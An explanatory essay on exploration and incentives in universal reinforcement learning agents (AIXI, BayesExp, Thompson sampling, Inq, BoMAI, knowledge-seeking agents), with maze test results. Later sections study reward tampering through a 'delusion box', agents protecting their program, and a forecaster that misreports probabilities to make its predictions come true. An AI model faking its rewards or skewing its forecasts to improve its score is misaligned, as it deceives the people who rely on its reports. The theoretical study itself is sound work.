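Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in all computable environments. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5, "down" always gives 0, and γ is 0.99. The next 29 rounds then account for just over a quarter of the remaining discount weight. If the agent pressed "down" 29 times in a row, its value at the start of the run would be at most 3/8, compared with the optimal 1/2. A strongly optimal agent can therefore do this only finitely many times, so after some round it never does it again.

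A second environment is identical to the first until after that last time. From then on, the 29th "down" in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later "down". The agent never presses "down" 29 times in a row again, so it never finds the reward, and its value is at most 0.5. An agent that started pressing "down" at once would have a value of about 0.75.

A weakly optimal agent could find this reward by exploring in longer runs that become rarer. Even this fails if the agent becomes more far-sighted with age, as it does with discount weights of 1/(k(k + 1)). At round t, half the remaining weight then lies beyond the next t rounds. An environment can contain a reward that appears only after the agent explores from round t to round 2t. To be sure of finding such rewards, the agent would have to explore like this infinitely often, and by the end of each run it would have spent half of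 its rounds so far on that run. If exploring reduces its reward, its average gap can't tend to zero. So for these discount weights, no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal.

No computable deterministic agent can meet the weak standard under any discount function, by an argument like Putnam's. Given such an agent, we can write an environment that runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the copy chooses. The agent gets no reward, while the best policy gets 1 every round. Lattimore and Hutter don't find this very worrying, because the environment has to be about as complex as the agent and built to defeat it. They add that an environment containing other learning agents might come closer to this.

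### Bursts of exploration

For a fixed γ, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that lists all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. In round t, it also starts exploring with probability 1/t, choosing its actions by coin flip for about log t rounds. With base-2 logarithms, it would explore in about 150 of the first million rounds.

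The agent never moves past the true environment on its list, so it eventually settles on one model. Suppose that acting on this model were significantly worse than optimal in a lasting share of rounds. Then, with probability 1, infinitely many bursts would start in such rounds. Each burst would have some fixed chance of following the truly optimal policy long enough to contradict the model. Eventually one would, and the agent would drop the model, which is impossible because it had already settled on it.

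This proof depends on very unlikely events. If a reward appears only after one particular sequence of 20 actions, a random burst has about a one in a million chance of finding it. The expected number of bursts in the first t rounds is about the natural logarithm of t, so a million bursts would take around e^1,000,000 rounds.

Lattimore's later agent, BayesExp, chooses its exploratory actions more carefully. It acts like AIXI unless the expected information gain from exploring is above a threshold, which falls towards zero over time. When the expected gain is above the threshold, the agent follows the most informative policy for a full effective horizon, meaning enough rounds to cover nearly all the remaining discount weight.

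In the two-action example with p = 0.05, trying the new action has an expected information gain of 0.286 bits. BayesExp tries the action as soon as its threshold falls below this value. After one try there is nothing left to learn, so it goes back to maximising reward.

Unlike AIXI, BayesExp does not weigh the reward it may lose by exploring. Leike and Hutter point out that it must take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It also studies parts of the environment that it already knows to be unrewarding, because it ranks experiments only by the information they provide.

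### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a method that explores without measuring information. The agent draws one environment at random according to its posterior weights, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. A Thompson sampler in effect averages over the policies that would be best in each environment, whereas AIXI follows the policy with the highest average value across environments.

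In the two-action example, each draw has a 5% chance of picking the environment where the new action gives a reward of 1, so the agent first tries that action on about the 20th draw on average. With γ = 0.9 and a horizon of 44 rounds, which covers 99% of the discount weight, that draw comes after more than 800 rounds. If the action gives 0, the agent keeps to the sampled policy until the 44 rounds are over and loses 22 units of reward. If AIXI's prior were favourable enough for it to try the new action at all, it would stop after one round and lose 0.5.

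Leike, Lattimore and colleagues report in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that the expected gap between the optimal value and the Thompson sampling agent's value tends to zero in every environment of any countable class, under any discount function. The agent can still perform badly for stretches while following a sampled policy, and it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

The paper also reports that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the discount function meets some conditions and the environment is recoverable. Regret is the total undiscounted reward an agent has lost compared with following the best policy from the start. An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible until round t, then switches to the optimal policy, can get nearly as much value from then on as if it had always followed that policy, with the shortfall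 tending to zero as t grows. This is a strong requirement when the discount factor γ is fixed, because the agent's horizon stays the same length and the environment has to allow ever faster recovery. An agent whose horizon grows has more time to repair its mistakes.

Thompson sampling, unlike AIXI, won't take an informative action unless that action is best in some environment it might draw. Suppose exactly one of a thousand levers gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and a sign shows which lever is the right one. In each possible environment, the best policy goes straight to the right lever, so a Thompson sampler never reads the sign. It tests levers one at a time and needs about 500 draws on average. AIXI would read the sign in the first round, giving up that round's reward. Leike and colleagues note that theorists overlooked this weakness for a long time because it doesn't arise in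 the simplest standard settings.

### An inquisitive learner

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Whether any such agent existed had been an open question. The proof about deterministic agents doesn't apply to Inq because Inq explores at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t still explores infinitely often, but its expected loss from exploring in round t tends to zero as t grows.

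Inq considers expeditions of every length m. An expedition is a plan for the next m rounds with the highest expected information gain. Inq takes the action prescribed by an m-round expedition that began k rounds ago with probability

min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · (expected information gain) }

where η is a constant. It does this for every m and every k below m. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. The second makes exploration fade when there is little left to learn. In all other cases, Inq acts like AIXI.

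In the two-action example with η = 1 and information in bits, the one-round expedition alone gives Inq a 29% chance of trying the new action in the first round. Longer expeditions are much harder to finish, because Inq doesn't commit to them and must choose the same one again every round. For a three-round expedition, the chance of choosing it in each round is at most 1/36, so the chance of completing it this way is at most one in 46,656. Committing to long expeditions would be more efficient, but the agent's value would then drop sharply each time it started one.

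The proof assumes a prior with finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn and its exploration probabilities tend to zero. This can happen only if the agent has almost nothing left to learn from even the most informative expeditions, and therefore little to learn from any other course of action. The true environment's posterior weight also stays above some positive level, so the agent's predictions must become accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of rounds, and it can then choose the best one.

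This is much stronger than on-policy convergence, and it also holds with a dogmatic prior. Departing from π would show whether hell exists, so Inq has an incentive to depart until it finds out.

The theorem requires a limit on how far-sighted the agent becomes. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with a growing horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Inq isn't computable when it considers all computable environments, though it can be for smaller classes. Its guarantee also doesn't limit how long it may take to perform well. Leike and colleagues make the same complaint about all such standards, because an agent may be lazy for any finite time and still count as optimal, even though discounting gives the early rounds most of the weight.

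### Tests in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared approximations of several of these agents using the AIXIjs software. Each agent starts in the top left corner of a 10 × 10 maze. In each round it can move one square or stay put, and it sees only which of the four neighbouring squares are walls. Moving over an empty square gives a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. One square contains a dispenser, which looks like any other square but gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 in each round the agent spends there. The best strategy is to walk to the dispenser and stay there, for an average reward of 75 a round.

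In the main comparison, the agents were given the layout of the maze and started with equal weights on the dispenser's possible positions. They used γ = 0.99, planned six rounds ahead and chose each action by simulating 600 possible futures. The results are averages over 50 runs per agent.

Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI, although it has the asymptotic guarantee that AIXI lacks. Aslanides reports that none of the 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser before round 50. One reason is that the sampled environment puts the dispenser on a particular square, so the agent walks there and waits until its next draw, which is a slow way to search unless the dispenser rarely gives reward. The other reason is that a sampled dispenser more than six steps away lies beyond the agent's planning horizon, so the agent has no useful plan. AIXI keeps moving because each empty square it visits shifts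 weight to the unvisited ones.

The comparison also depends on how much computation each agent gets. A Thompson sampler simulates one environment at a time, which takes less computation than simulating the whole mixture. When both agents looked ten rounds ahead and had 100 milliseconds per action, the gap narrowed. Thompson sampling also did better than Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action directly, when Q-learning explored by occasionally making random moves.

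These tests are consistent with the theorems. At γ = 0.99, six rounds carry only about 6% of the discount weight, so the sampler kept to each sample for far less than the effective horizon that its guarantee assumes. The maze also favours AIXI, because the agent's prior includes the true environment and makes searching worthwhile.

Even so, AIXI showed the expected weakness, having largely stopped exploring by about round 150. Aslanides and colleagues show a run in a 20 × 20 maze where the agent had to learn the layout and there could be several dispensers. AIXI explored much of the maze, then settled at a poorer dispenser without finding the best one.

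The choice of model also had a large effect. In the 10 × 10 maze, AIXI explored more when it modelled each square separately than when its model included the maze layout and the fact that there was only one dispenser. With the separate model, finding one dispenser doesn't rule out a better one elsewhere. Aslanides and colleagues report that AIXI performed significantly better with the separate model, but Aslanides had earlier reported a lower average reward with it, because the agent sometimes left the only dispenser to keep looking.

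Cohen and colleagues used the same software to test Inq, again with 50 runs, γ = 0.99 and a horizon of six. In 10 × 10 mazes, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. In 20 × 20 mazes, Inq matched BayesExp, but Thompson sampling did worse, probably because more of the dispensers it sampled were out of reach. They note that exploring such a maze well only requires visiting new squares. A wrong turn delays the agent by a few rounds but never permanently prevents it from succeeding, so these tests can't show how the agents would do in a more dangerous environment.

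### Traps

Suppose instead that the new action is to open a door. After that, the agent will receive a reward of either 1 in every later round, with probability p, or 0 in every later round, whatever it does. It can't go back to the action that gives a reward of 0.5.

For AIXI, opening the door has value p and leaving it shut has value 1/2, so it opens the door only if p > 1/2, whatever the discount factor γ. Patience makes no difference here because the bad outcome lasts as long as the good one, whereas more patience made the agent more willing to experiment when it could go back after a bad result.

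The exploring agents don't make this distinction. At p = 0.05, opening the door has the same expected information gain as trying the harmless action did, 0.286 bits. BayesExp opens it once its threshold is low enough, and Inq is just as likely as before to open it in the first round. A Thompson sampler opens it the first time it draws the favourable environment. All three will probably end up with nothing.

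No other way of exploring can guarantee asymptotic optimality without risking traps. Two environments can look the same until the agent opens a door, which has treasure behind it in one and a trap in the other. An agent that never opens the door isn't optimal in the environment with the treasure, but an agent that opens it falls into the trap in the other. Leike and colleagues conclude that, in general, an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. This holds however likely the trap is and however small the treasure. To guarantee asymptotic optimality, an agent that was 99.9999% sure of the trap would still have to open the door, even if the treasure gave a reward of only 0.6 a round.

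An agent that falls into the trap can still be asymptotically optimal, because its performance is compared only with what is still achievable. Cohen and colleagues point out that even an agent that kills itself in the first round, and receives a reward of 0 from then on, is asymptotically optimal.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter later concluded that in worlds with irreversible dangers, an agent that tries everything is eventually destroyed or disabled. This is the strongest reason not to treat AIXI's lack of exploration as simply a defect. An agent that never opens a door may have a dogmatic prior or good reason to expect a trap, and its record of predictions would look the same in either case.

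### An explorer or a better prior?

Two obvious ways to repair AIXI are to add a rule that makes it explore, or to give it a better prior and let it keep maximising expected reward.

The argument for a better prior is that AIXI already explores as much as its beliefs justify. If only one new action in twenty is good, an agent with p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9 is right not to try one, and forcing it to do so lowers its expected reward. On this view, when the agent loses 0.5 a round forever because it underestimated an action, the problem is that its 5% estimate was too low. A better prior would also help the agent identify actions it should not try, which a rule based on information gain can't do.

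One maze test shows how much a suitable prior can help. Aslanides and colleagues tested an agent that acts on the simplest environment not yet ruled out, as in minimum description length. They counted environments with the dispenser near the start as simpler. When the dispenser was near the start and always paid, this agent clearly beat AIXI with equal weights on all environments, which often went deep into the maze before checking nearby squares. Aslanides reports that the same agent failed when the dispenser paid only some of the time, probably because a step without reward no longer ruled out a square, so the agent kept waiting there.

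Nobody knows how to specify a good prior in general. One proposal is to accept only universal machines that have short translations to and from some reference machine. This would exclude the indifference prior, whose machine has no programs shorter than m bits, but it is much less effective against dogmatic priors. According to Leike and Hutter, the dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, or ten bits when ε is 1/1024. The translation in the other direction mainly describes π and ε, so it is also short if π is a simple policy such as "do nothing". The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the reference.

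Even a sensible prior can't make AIXI explore forever in every environment where it should. Suppose there are infinitely many doors, all safe to open, and at most one hides a treasure that pays 1 a round. The agent gives a weight of one half to there being no treasure and divides the other half among the doors. However it divides that half, the combined weight of the unopened doors must shrink towards zero as it opens them in turn, while "no treasure" keeps its half. Eventually, the probability that one of the remaining doors hides the treasure falls below 1 − γ. Another try then wouldn't be worth 0.5 even if it opened all the remaining doors at once. A better prior can improve the order of the search, but AIXI will still give up after finitely many doors, even if the treasure is behind the next one.

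That failure is easy to accept if the prior is roughly right, since the treasure probably isn't there, but it matters more if the prior is arbitrary. An exploration rule is therefore most useful where mistakes do little harm and nobody trusts the prior, and most harmful where a single mistake can't be undone. Leike and Hutter leave open what standard a generally intelligent agent should meet.

BoMAI, an agent that Cohen designed with Badri Vellambi and Hutter, separates exploration from the pursuit of reward. It acts in episodes of fixed length, and in each one it maximises only the reward from that episode. In the two-action example with episodes of 20 rounds, this aim would lead it to try the new action at the start of an episode only if p is above 1/21. The calculation ignores later episodes, although what the agent learns may be useful in thousands of them.

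BoMAI therefore needs a separate rule for exploring. It sometimes lets a human control a whole episode, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. The human chooses what to try, whereas Inq seeks the most informative action regardless of danger, so BoMAI's exploration is only as safe as the human's judgement. BoMAI aims to eventually do at least as well as the human, which is a weaker goal than asymptotic optimality, so it may never find a reward that no person would think to look for.

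## Agents rewarded for predicting well or for learning

AIXI maximises whatever reward it receives, so its designers could use Bayes score as the reward. In each round, the agent would choose an action, state its probabilities for the next observation, and receive the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual observation. A passive predictor can improve its score only by predicting better, but this agent could also choose actions that make its observations easier to predict.

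### Three rooms

Suppose the agent enters one of three rooms each round. In the dark room nothing changes, and the agent knows this. In the fair-coin room someone tosses a fair coin. In the biased-coin room someone tosses a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent initially gives each bias a probability of 1/2.

The agent loses nothing in the dark room and 1 bit a round in the fair-coin room. It also loses 1 bit on the first toss of the biased coin, because it gives heads a probability of 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. But someone who knew the bias would expect to lose only 0.469 bits on that toss. The difference of 0.531 bits is the expected information gain. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent becomes 90% sure of one bias, and its uncertainty about the bias falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits.

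| Room | Expected score (bits) | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Biased coin, first toss | −1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Biased coin, bias known | −0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

The second toss of the biased coin has an expected information gain of 0.211 bits and the third 0.120. Over an unlimited number of tosses, the expected gains add up to 1 bit, the agent's whole initial uncertainty about the bias.

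A score maximiser stays in the dark room forever. Its total score is 0, the highest possible, and it never learns the bias of the coin. An agent that seeks surprise prefers the fair coin, which never becomes more predictable. It may try the biased coin once, since the first toss is just as surprising, but that coin's tosses soon become less surprising.

An agent that seeks information chooses the biased coin. In principle it never stops tossing it, because each further toss has a tiny expected gain and the other rooms have none. If there were a second coin of unknown bias, an agent looking one round ahead would switch to it after tossing the first coin once, because the expected gain would be 0.531 bits from the second coin and 0.211 bits from tossing the first again.

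Rewarding the score maximiser for a small shortfall relative to someone who knows the truth would stop penalising it for noise that nobody could predict, but would still give it no reason to learn. The dark room and the fair coin would be equally good, with no shortfall, and the biased coin would still be worse, with an expected shortfall of 0.531 bits. Information gain is this reward with the opposite sign, so the information seeker goes wherever it expects the largest shortfall.

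### The dark-room problem

The same puzzle comes up in neuroscience. According to the free energy principle, associated with Karl Friston, living things act to reduce surprise. Surprise here means minus the log probability of their sensations under their own model of the world, which is Bayes score with the sign reversed. A review titled *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who objects that anyone who wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes the same problem for an artificial agent, which would avoid places that are more surprising but better for its survival.

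The reviewer replies that surprise is always relative to a model, and that models differ between species and individuals. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that most agents would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room. For example, if an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/1024 in each round, every dark round adds 10 bits of surprise, so the animal can lower its surprise by leaving.

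This reply works only if the animal's expectation of light stays fixed no matter what the animal experiences. A learner that updates by Laplace's rule would give darkness a probability of about 99.9% after a thousand dark rounds, and a far-sighted one would foresee that the penalty was temporary. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* more or less accepts that the expectation must be fixed. Minimising free energy only makes an agent's beliefs fit the world unless the agent has built-in preferences, in which case it also leads the agent towards the sensations it prefers. These preferences can differ between species, since a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark and people don't.

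A fixed expectation of this kind is a reward function written as a probability distribution. It may well describe animals, which need food and water, but it doesn't help an agent whose reward is the score of its own updated predictions. *FEPS* instead adds a term for information gain, so the more the agent expects to learn from an action, the more likely it is to choose it. A parameter ζ sets the strength of this effect.

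### The prediction-seeking agent

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defines a prediction-seeking agent by replacing AIXI's reward with a utility of 1 for each correct guess of the next observation and 0 for each wrong one. The agent always guesses the observation that its universal prior makes most probable, and it weights each of the next m rounds equally. This utility counts correct guesses rather than using a log score, but it has the same effect in the three rooms. The agent is right every time in the dark room, half the time with the fair coin, and at most 90% of the time with the biased coin.

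The agent may also be able to build its own dark room. Ring and Orseau imagine a delusion box, a device between the agent and the world that changes the agent's observations using any program the agent gives it. They argue that the prediction seeker will program the box to produce a predictable sequence.

They argue that the agent discovers the delusion box long before it understands the world, and then has no reason to go on trying to understand it. A universal predictor makes roughly log₂ (1/w) errors before it learns that it is in a set of environments with prior weight w. If all environments with a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/1024, the agent needs about ten errors to become convinced that it has such a box. Learning the rest of a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe could require a hundred times as many.

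An agent that maximises ordinary reward uses the box too. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 when r is 0.5. It only has to fake the reward and can leave its other observations alone, whereas the prediction seeker has to replace everything it sees and so can no longer observe the real environment. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims without fully proving them, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to find the box.

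### Seeking surprise

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent does the opposite of the prediction seeker. It tries to minimize the probability of its whole history a fixed number of rounds ahead, so it looks for observations that rule out as many environments as possible. It avoids the delusion box because it would learn nothing about the outside world from a sequence it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be best suited to building a general intelligence.

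Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes the knowledge-seeking agent as halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI, since it acts but needs no teacher to give it rewards. Aslanides and colleagues give two versions, whose utilities depend on the probability ξ(e) that the agent's mixture ξ gave to the percept e it has just received. The Shannon version's utility is −log₂ ξ(e), and the square version's is −ξ(e). The Shannon utility is exactly minus the Bayes score, so an agent that seeks surprise and an agent that maximises its Bayes score could share all their beliefs and rank every plan in opposite orders.

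Seeking surprise is a good way to learn if every environment in the pool is deterministic. The agent can then be unsure of the next percept only because it is unsure which environment it is in. More generally, the expected surprise has two parts:

Σ w(ν) · H(ν) + Σ w(ν) · D(ν‖ξ)

The w(ν) are the current posterior weights. H(ν) is the entropy of the next percept according to ν, so the first sum measures the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the truth. The second sum is the expected information gain. For the first toss, the two sums are 0.469 and 0.531 with the biased coin, and 1 and 0 with the fair coin. In a deterministic environment the first sum is zero, so surprise and information gain are the same.

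*Novelty or Surprise?* illustrates the difference with a television screen that shows white noise. Each new pattern of dots is extremely improbable, so it is very surprising, but it barely changes the viewer's beliefs. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau admitted that his agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and said this could fairly be called a kind of self-delusion. That weakens Ring and Orseau's conclusion, because their environments are deterministic programs, and a knowledge seeker that refuses the delusion box can still get stuck in front of a noisy screen.

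*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses two possible environments to show that the agent can also mistake the leak in a semimeasure for something to learn. After action α, the environment ends with probability 90%. Otherwise the agent sees a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other, so α can tell them apart. After action β, the environment ends with probability 50%, and otherwise the agent sees a 0 in both. If the two environments are equally likely and the agent doesn't rescale its probabilities, α has an expected surprise of 0.432 bits and β has 0.5, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. With rescaled probabilities, α has a value of 1 bit and β has 0.

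### Seeking information

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) solves the problem of noise by rewarding the agent for what it learns. The agent's utility in each round is the entropy of its weights before the new percept minus their entropy afterwards. The expected utility is the second sum in the formula above, Σ w(ν) · D(ν‖ξ), so noise no longer adds to it.

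A single percept can make the agent less certain, which gives it negative utility. If the biased coin lands heads and then tails, the agent returns to even odds between the two biases and loses the 0.531 bits it gained from the heads. The expected gain from a percept is never negative, though.

Leike and Hutter report that the surprise seeker and the information seeker are both strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. "Optimal" refers to each agent's own utility, so neither agent is guaranteed any reward. The information seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI is not guaranteed to do. Orseau and colleagues prove this for stochastic environments too. The information seeker learns more because its utility depends on finding out where its beliefs are wrong, and because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*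 points out, it never has to weigh exploration against anything else.

Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, whereas some exploring agents walk into traps to find out what is there. A trap ends all further learning, so an agent that plans far ahead to gain information has a reason to stay out while there is more to discover elsewhere. But it seeks only information. If a door leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever, and the agent has nothing left to learn outside, it will open the door even if it is 95% sure the reward will be 0.

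Neither kind of agent is computable, but Leike and Hutter prove that near-optimal versions of both are limit computable when the number of rounds is limited. This means a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action. They use this result to build a version of BayesExp that is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Noisy tiles

Aslanides and colleagues compared the three agents in the AIXIjs mazes, scoring each by the share of the maze it explored. One tile produced random percepts from a large set, so each percept was less probable than anything the agent expected to see elsewhere. Aslanides reports that the Shannon and square agents fixated on this tile and stopped exploring, while the information seeker explored normally.

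The reward dispenser can have the same effect. Because it gives a reward only 75% of the time, even an agent that knows all about it faces an average of 0.811 bits of surprise a round. In one set of tests, the agents knew the layout of the maze but not the dispenser's position. Once they found the dispenser, it was the only thing they couldn't predict, and the two surprise seekers stayed there. The information seeker had nothing more to learn, so it wandered at random and explored only slightly more than they did.

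The difference was much larger when the agents modelled each square separately and had to learn the layout. In one run shown by Aslanides and colleagues, the information seeker found the dispenser at about round 36, ignored it and had discovered over 90% of the maze by round 440. It could still gain a little information by revisiting squares, because each visit refined its estimate of how often that square gave a reward.

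Aslanides also measured how much reward the surprise seekers collected, although they weren't designed to seek it. When the agents knew the layout, both surprise seekers collected significantly more than AIXI, and he had no good explanation. They got some reward because the dispenser was the only noisy tile and so attracted them, but that doesn't explain why AIXI, which was designed to maximize reward, got less.

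### A reward without a lower limit

AIXI's rewards must lie in a fixed range, but the log score has no lower limit. This is less of a problem for planning, because an agent calculates its expected score using its own probabilities, and with k possible percepts it never expects to lose more than log₂ k bits in a round. The agent assigns a probability of 2^(−1,000,000,000) to an outcome that would lose it a billion bits, so that outcome adds almost nothing to the expected loss.

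The guarantees are harder to keep because the proof of on-policy value convergence works only for bounded rewards. Without a bound, two distributions can assign nearly the same probability to every event and still give very different expected rewards. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of one in a million and the agent gives it 2^(−1,000,000,000). The two probabilities differ by only about a millionth, and the agent expects to lose almost nothing from this outcome. But it loses a billion bits each time the outcome occurs, which averages 1,000 bits a round.

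One fix is to cap the loss in each round at, say, 20 bits, but the score is then no longer proper for rare events. If an event has a probability below about one in 386,000, a forecaster gets a better expected score by reporting zero than by reporting the true probability.

A better fix is to set a minimum for the agent's probabilities. With two possible percepts, it can report a blend of 99.9% of its own prediction and 0.1% of a fair coin. No outcome then gets a probability below 1/2000, so the loss in a round is always below 11 bits, and 1 + (score)/11 lies between 0 and 1. The blending adds at most 0.0014 bits to the loss in a round, but it does so in every round, so the agent's total extra loss compared with predicting from the true probabilities no longer has a constant limit. The fair coin's share could shrink over time fast enough to keep the total added loss finite, but then the minimum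 probability would fall towards zero and the loss in a round would again have no fixed limit.

Brier's quadratic scoring rule is bounded and proper, so it could serve as the reward without modification, but unlike the log score, it does not sum to the log probability of the data.

The Shannon agent has the opposite problem, since its utility has no upper limit. This mattered in practice for Aslanides and colleagues, because their planning method requires a known range of possible utilities. For the square agent the range is −1 to 0. For the information seeker, starting with equal weights on 100 possible positions of the dispenser, they could use 0 to 6.6 bits. For the Shannon agent they had to choose an arbitrary upper limit.

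### Giving up score now for score later

A passive predictor that maximises its score round by round also maximises its expected total, but an agent that acts has no such assurance.

Suppose someone locks the dark room and replaces the fair coin with one known to land heads 80% of the time. The expected loss on this coin is 0.722 bits a round. On the biased coin it is 1 bit for the first toss, 0.680 for the second, and eventually about 0.469 a round. An agent that looks one round ahead always chooses the 80% coin. An agent that looks two or three rounds ahead also chooses it on the first toss, even allowing for the option to try the biased coin and switch back. An agent that looks four rounds ahead starts with the biased coin, because its expected loss over four tosses is at most 2.876 bits, compared with 2.888 for the 80% coin. So a far-sighted score maximiser sometimes explores, but only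 to find something easier to predict.

The agent may also change the world to make it more predictable. Suppose it is in the fair-coin room and can press a button that jams the coin for good. In the round when it presses the button, a display shows one of 32 random symbols, so the agent loses 5 bits. That is 4 bits more than usual, but it saves 1 bit in every round afterwards. With discount factor γ, pressing the button is worthwhile if γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 4, which means γ must be above 0.8, so a short-sighted agent leaves the coin alone.

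Ring and Orseau describe a harder version of this trade-off, in which the environment can rewrite the agent's program. (In an earlier companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment could read the program but not change it.) A prediction seeker inside its delusion box can get every prediction right for as long as its program survives. To protect the program, it needs information about the outside world, but this information is hard to predict and leads to errors. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect the agent will find the box very tempting anyway.

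### Forecasts that influence what they forecast

Even an agent whose only action is to state a probability can affect its data if people react to its reports. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability of a bank run each morning. If she reports more than 50%, depositors get nervous and a run happens with probability 90%. Otherwise, it happens with probability 30%.

She can honestly report either 90% or 30%, because whichever she reports becomes the true probability. Her expected loss is 0.469 bits a day if she reports 90% and 0.881 if she reports 30%. A forecaster who maximises her log score therefore reports 90% and causes the runs she predicts. She doesn't need to be far-sighted, because the report affects the outcome on the same day.

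If the influence is smoother, a score maximiser may not be honest at all. Let f(p) be the probability of the event when the forecaster reports p. If f is continuous, there is always at least one honest report, with f(p) = p. Suppose the forecaster is at such a point and raises her report slightly. For a proper scoring rule, the change in the report itself has no effect on her expected score to a first approximation, because an honest report is already the best one for a fixed probability. What remains is the effect of changing the probability of the event:

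f′(p) · (score if the event happens − score if it does not)

This is zero only if her report has no influence at that point or if she would get the same score either way, which under the log score happens only at p = 50%. At any other honest report where she has some influence, she can improve her expected score by misreporting.

Even 50% may be a bad choice for her. If f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, 50% is the only honest report, and her expected loss is 1 bit. Reporting 96.3% raises the probability of the event to 87.0% and reduces her expected loss to 0.664 bits. (By symmetry, 3.7% is just as good.) The best report under the log score is therefore both self-fulfilling and 9 percentage points too confident.

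The size of the error has a limit. When f is smooth, setting the slope of the expected log score to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · p(1 − p) · ln (p/(1 − p))

The factor multiplying f′(p) is at most 0.224 in absolute value. So if moving the report by one percentage point moves the true probability by at most half a point, the forecaster's best report is wrong by at most about 11 points.

With two outcomes, another proper rule can make the error as small as we like. Its reward is e^(kp) · (1/k + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(kp) · (1/k − p) if it doesn't, where k is a large constant. If the best report is between 0 and 1, p − f(p) equals f′(p)/k there. In the example with k = 100, the forecaster reports 54% and the true probability is 53.2%. But the rewards vary enormously, because the gap between the two rewards is e^100 times larger for a report near 1 than for a report near 0. A forecaster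 who thinks an event is unlikely therefore has almost no reason to estimate its probability carefully. The rule also rewards only accuracy, so if there are several honest reports, as in the bank example, it still gives her a reason to prefer one of them.

Limiting how far ahead the forecaster looks reduces only her incentive to influence later rounds. Suppose the bank's depositors don't react on the same day, but a single report of 95% or more would make them permanently nervous and raise the daily probability of a run from 30% to 90%. If the forecaster reports 95% when she believes 30%, she expects to lose 2.17 bits more that day than with an honest report, and 0.41 bits less on every later day. The false report is worthwhile to her if γ is above 0.84. A forecaster who cares only about today's score reports 30%, and BoMAI's fixed episodes limit its incentives in a similar way. In the original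 example, where depositors react at once, this forecaster still reports 90%. Keeping the forecasts secret until the day is over would remove both problems, but then nobody could use them.

A forecaster can cause runs without trying to. Suppose a program applies Laplace's rule to the record of past runs and publishes the result each morning, and depositors react as in the original example. Its first report is 50%, so the probability of a run that day is 30%. Whenever past runs outnumber quiet days, the program reports more than 50% and a run becomes more likely. There is a 40% chance that its reports settle near 90% and a 60% chance that they settle near 30%. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities in both cases, and the first few days largely determine which one occurs.
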